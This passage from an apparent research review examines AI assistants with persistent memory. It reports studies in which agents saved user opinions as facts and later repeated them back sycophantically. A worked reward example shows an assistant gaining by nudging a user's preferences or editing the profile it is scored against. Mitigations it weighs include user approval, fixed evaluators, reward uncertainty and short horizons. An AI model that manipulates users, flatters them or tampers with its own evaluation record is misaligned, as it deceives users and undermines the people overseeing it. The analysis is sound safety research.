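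The later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs if the agent had saved it and in 35.6% if it hadn't. Agents may save the more persuasive claims, which would exaggerate the difference, but even within the same task the difference was 28.4 points. In 38.8% of runs, the agent saved the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for instance by recording an opinion as a fact. The newest models relied on claims less often overall, but saving still raised their rate from 16.8% to 40.8%.

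The writing step seems to matter in other systems too. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in models with memory systems than in models that read the plain chat history, and traced much of the increase to the extraction of memories. But in a control experiment for *PersistBench*, five models without memories still failed about 30% of the sycophancy tests. The judge could see the memories in both conditions, so it may have failed some answers that agreed with them only by chance.

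Together, these findings suggest a loop in which the exporter states an opinion, and the assistant saves it as a fact and later repeats it to the exporter as advice. The studies measure only the agents' answers, so they do not show whether users become more convinced as a result.

### Confirming what the agent writes

Zhang and colleagues ask the user to approve writes to skills and inferred profile changes. This protects the record from information the agent made up, provided that the user reads the proposals. In Mao and colleagues' tasks, approval would probably have stopped some exaggerated notes but not the claims themselves, because the users had made and believed them. Approval also doesn't stop the agent from nudging the user, since an exporter who has come to prefer quick deals will approve a note that says so.

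Mao and colleagues tested other ways to limit the effect of saved claims on MiniMax-M3. The table shows the percentage of runs in which later answers on the same subject still relied on a saved claim.

| | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 36.3 | 37.9 |
| User takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| User asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3 | 31.6 |
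| Agent treats every note as unverified | 27.8 | 29.4 |

Correcting the note helped more than taking the claim back in conversation. Even so, about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two turns of correction, perhaps because the agent often added a correction beside the claim. A strong instruction not to save the claim worked about as well as correcting the note afterwards.

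### A fixed evaluator

A designer can also score the assistant against something it can't write to, such as a copy of the profile that the exporter approved in January. Editing the working profile then adds no reward, and nudging loses by 30 to 10. The drawback is lock-in, because the assistant is still scored on the January preferences if the exporter's preferences later change. The exporter could approve a new copy every year, but Carroll and colleagues warn that someone whose preferences the system has already changed may simply reaffirm them.

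A fixed standard can still reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views, although the request to Claude had not mentioned agreement. Small models trained with rules that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained with rules that emphasised the opposite values. The researchers chose the values because judges that applied them tended to favour sycophantic answers, so a typical set of rules would probably have a smaller effect.

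### Uncertainty about the reward

If the exporter's real wishes define the reward and the profile is only evidence of them, the assistant gains nothing by changing the profile. It learns nothing new about the exporter from a line it invented, but it might by asking a question. The assistant therefore needs a record of where each line came from, and in Mao and colleagues' tests the note omitted the source in 25% of runs.

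Current agents don't calculate such probabilities, but a prompt can produce a rough version of the same caution. Shao and colleagues told their models to use memories only for reference and to decide independently, which reduced the rate of harmful shortcuts from 71.8% to 51.4%. Treating every note as unverified was also the most effective correction in the table above.

Uncertainty gives weaker protection against nudging. Suppose the assistant isn't sure which preferences should count, and gives the later ones weight p and the original ones weight 1 − p. Nudging is then worth 40p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 30p, which exceeds 30 when p is above 2/3. If the assistant took the exporter's new enthusiasm as evidence of what the exporter wanted all along, nudging would raise p.

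### Short horizons

Judged by the preferences held at the time, nudging lowers the reward by 2 in the first session and raises it by 1 in each later one, so the total gain becomes positive only in the fourth session. An assistant that plans over three sessions or fewer therefore has no reason to nudge. If the assistant instead discounts future sessions by a factor of γ per session, nudging increases its total discounted reward when γ is above 2/3.

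But the question about delivery terms is worth asking only when γ is at least 5/6, so any γ high enough to make the assistant ask also makes it nudge. The exact thresholds come from invented numbers, but both actions give up reward now for more reward from the same user later, so a horizon short enough to remove the incentive to influence users can also remove the incentive to learn about them.

Short horizons don't remove all harmful influence either. Clickbait, an example from Carroll and colleagues, gets a click today but reduces the user's trust later. A system that considers only the next click will use it, but a longer horizon gives the system a reason not to. Williams and colleagues' models learned to manipulate users in conversations of only one or two turns. Training over up to ten turns didn't make them significantly more harmful, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

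A designer could combine a short horizon with the shaping reward described earlier, which rewards the assistant immediately for obtaining a useful answer. The assistant would then ask about delivery terms, but it would have no reason to nudge the user, because nudging would still reduce the current session's reward by 2 with no gain within the horizon. Because the shaping reward depends on what the profile contains, the assistant could also earn it by inventing an answer, so the exporter would have to confirm each one. The assistant could still benefit from influencing the user if the gain came within the same session, and it would have no reason to ask about anything the designer hadn't listed.
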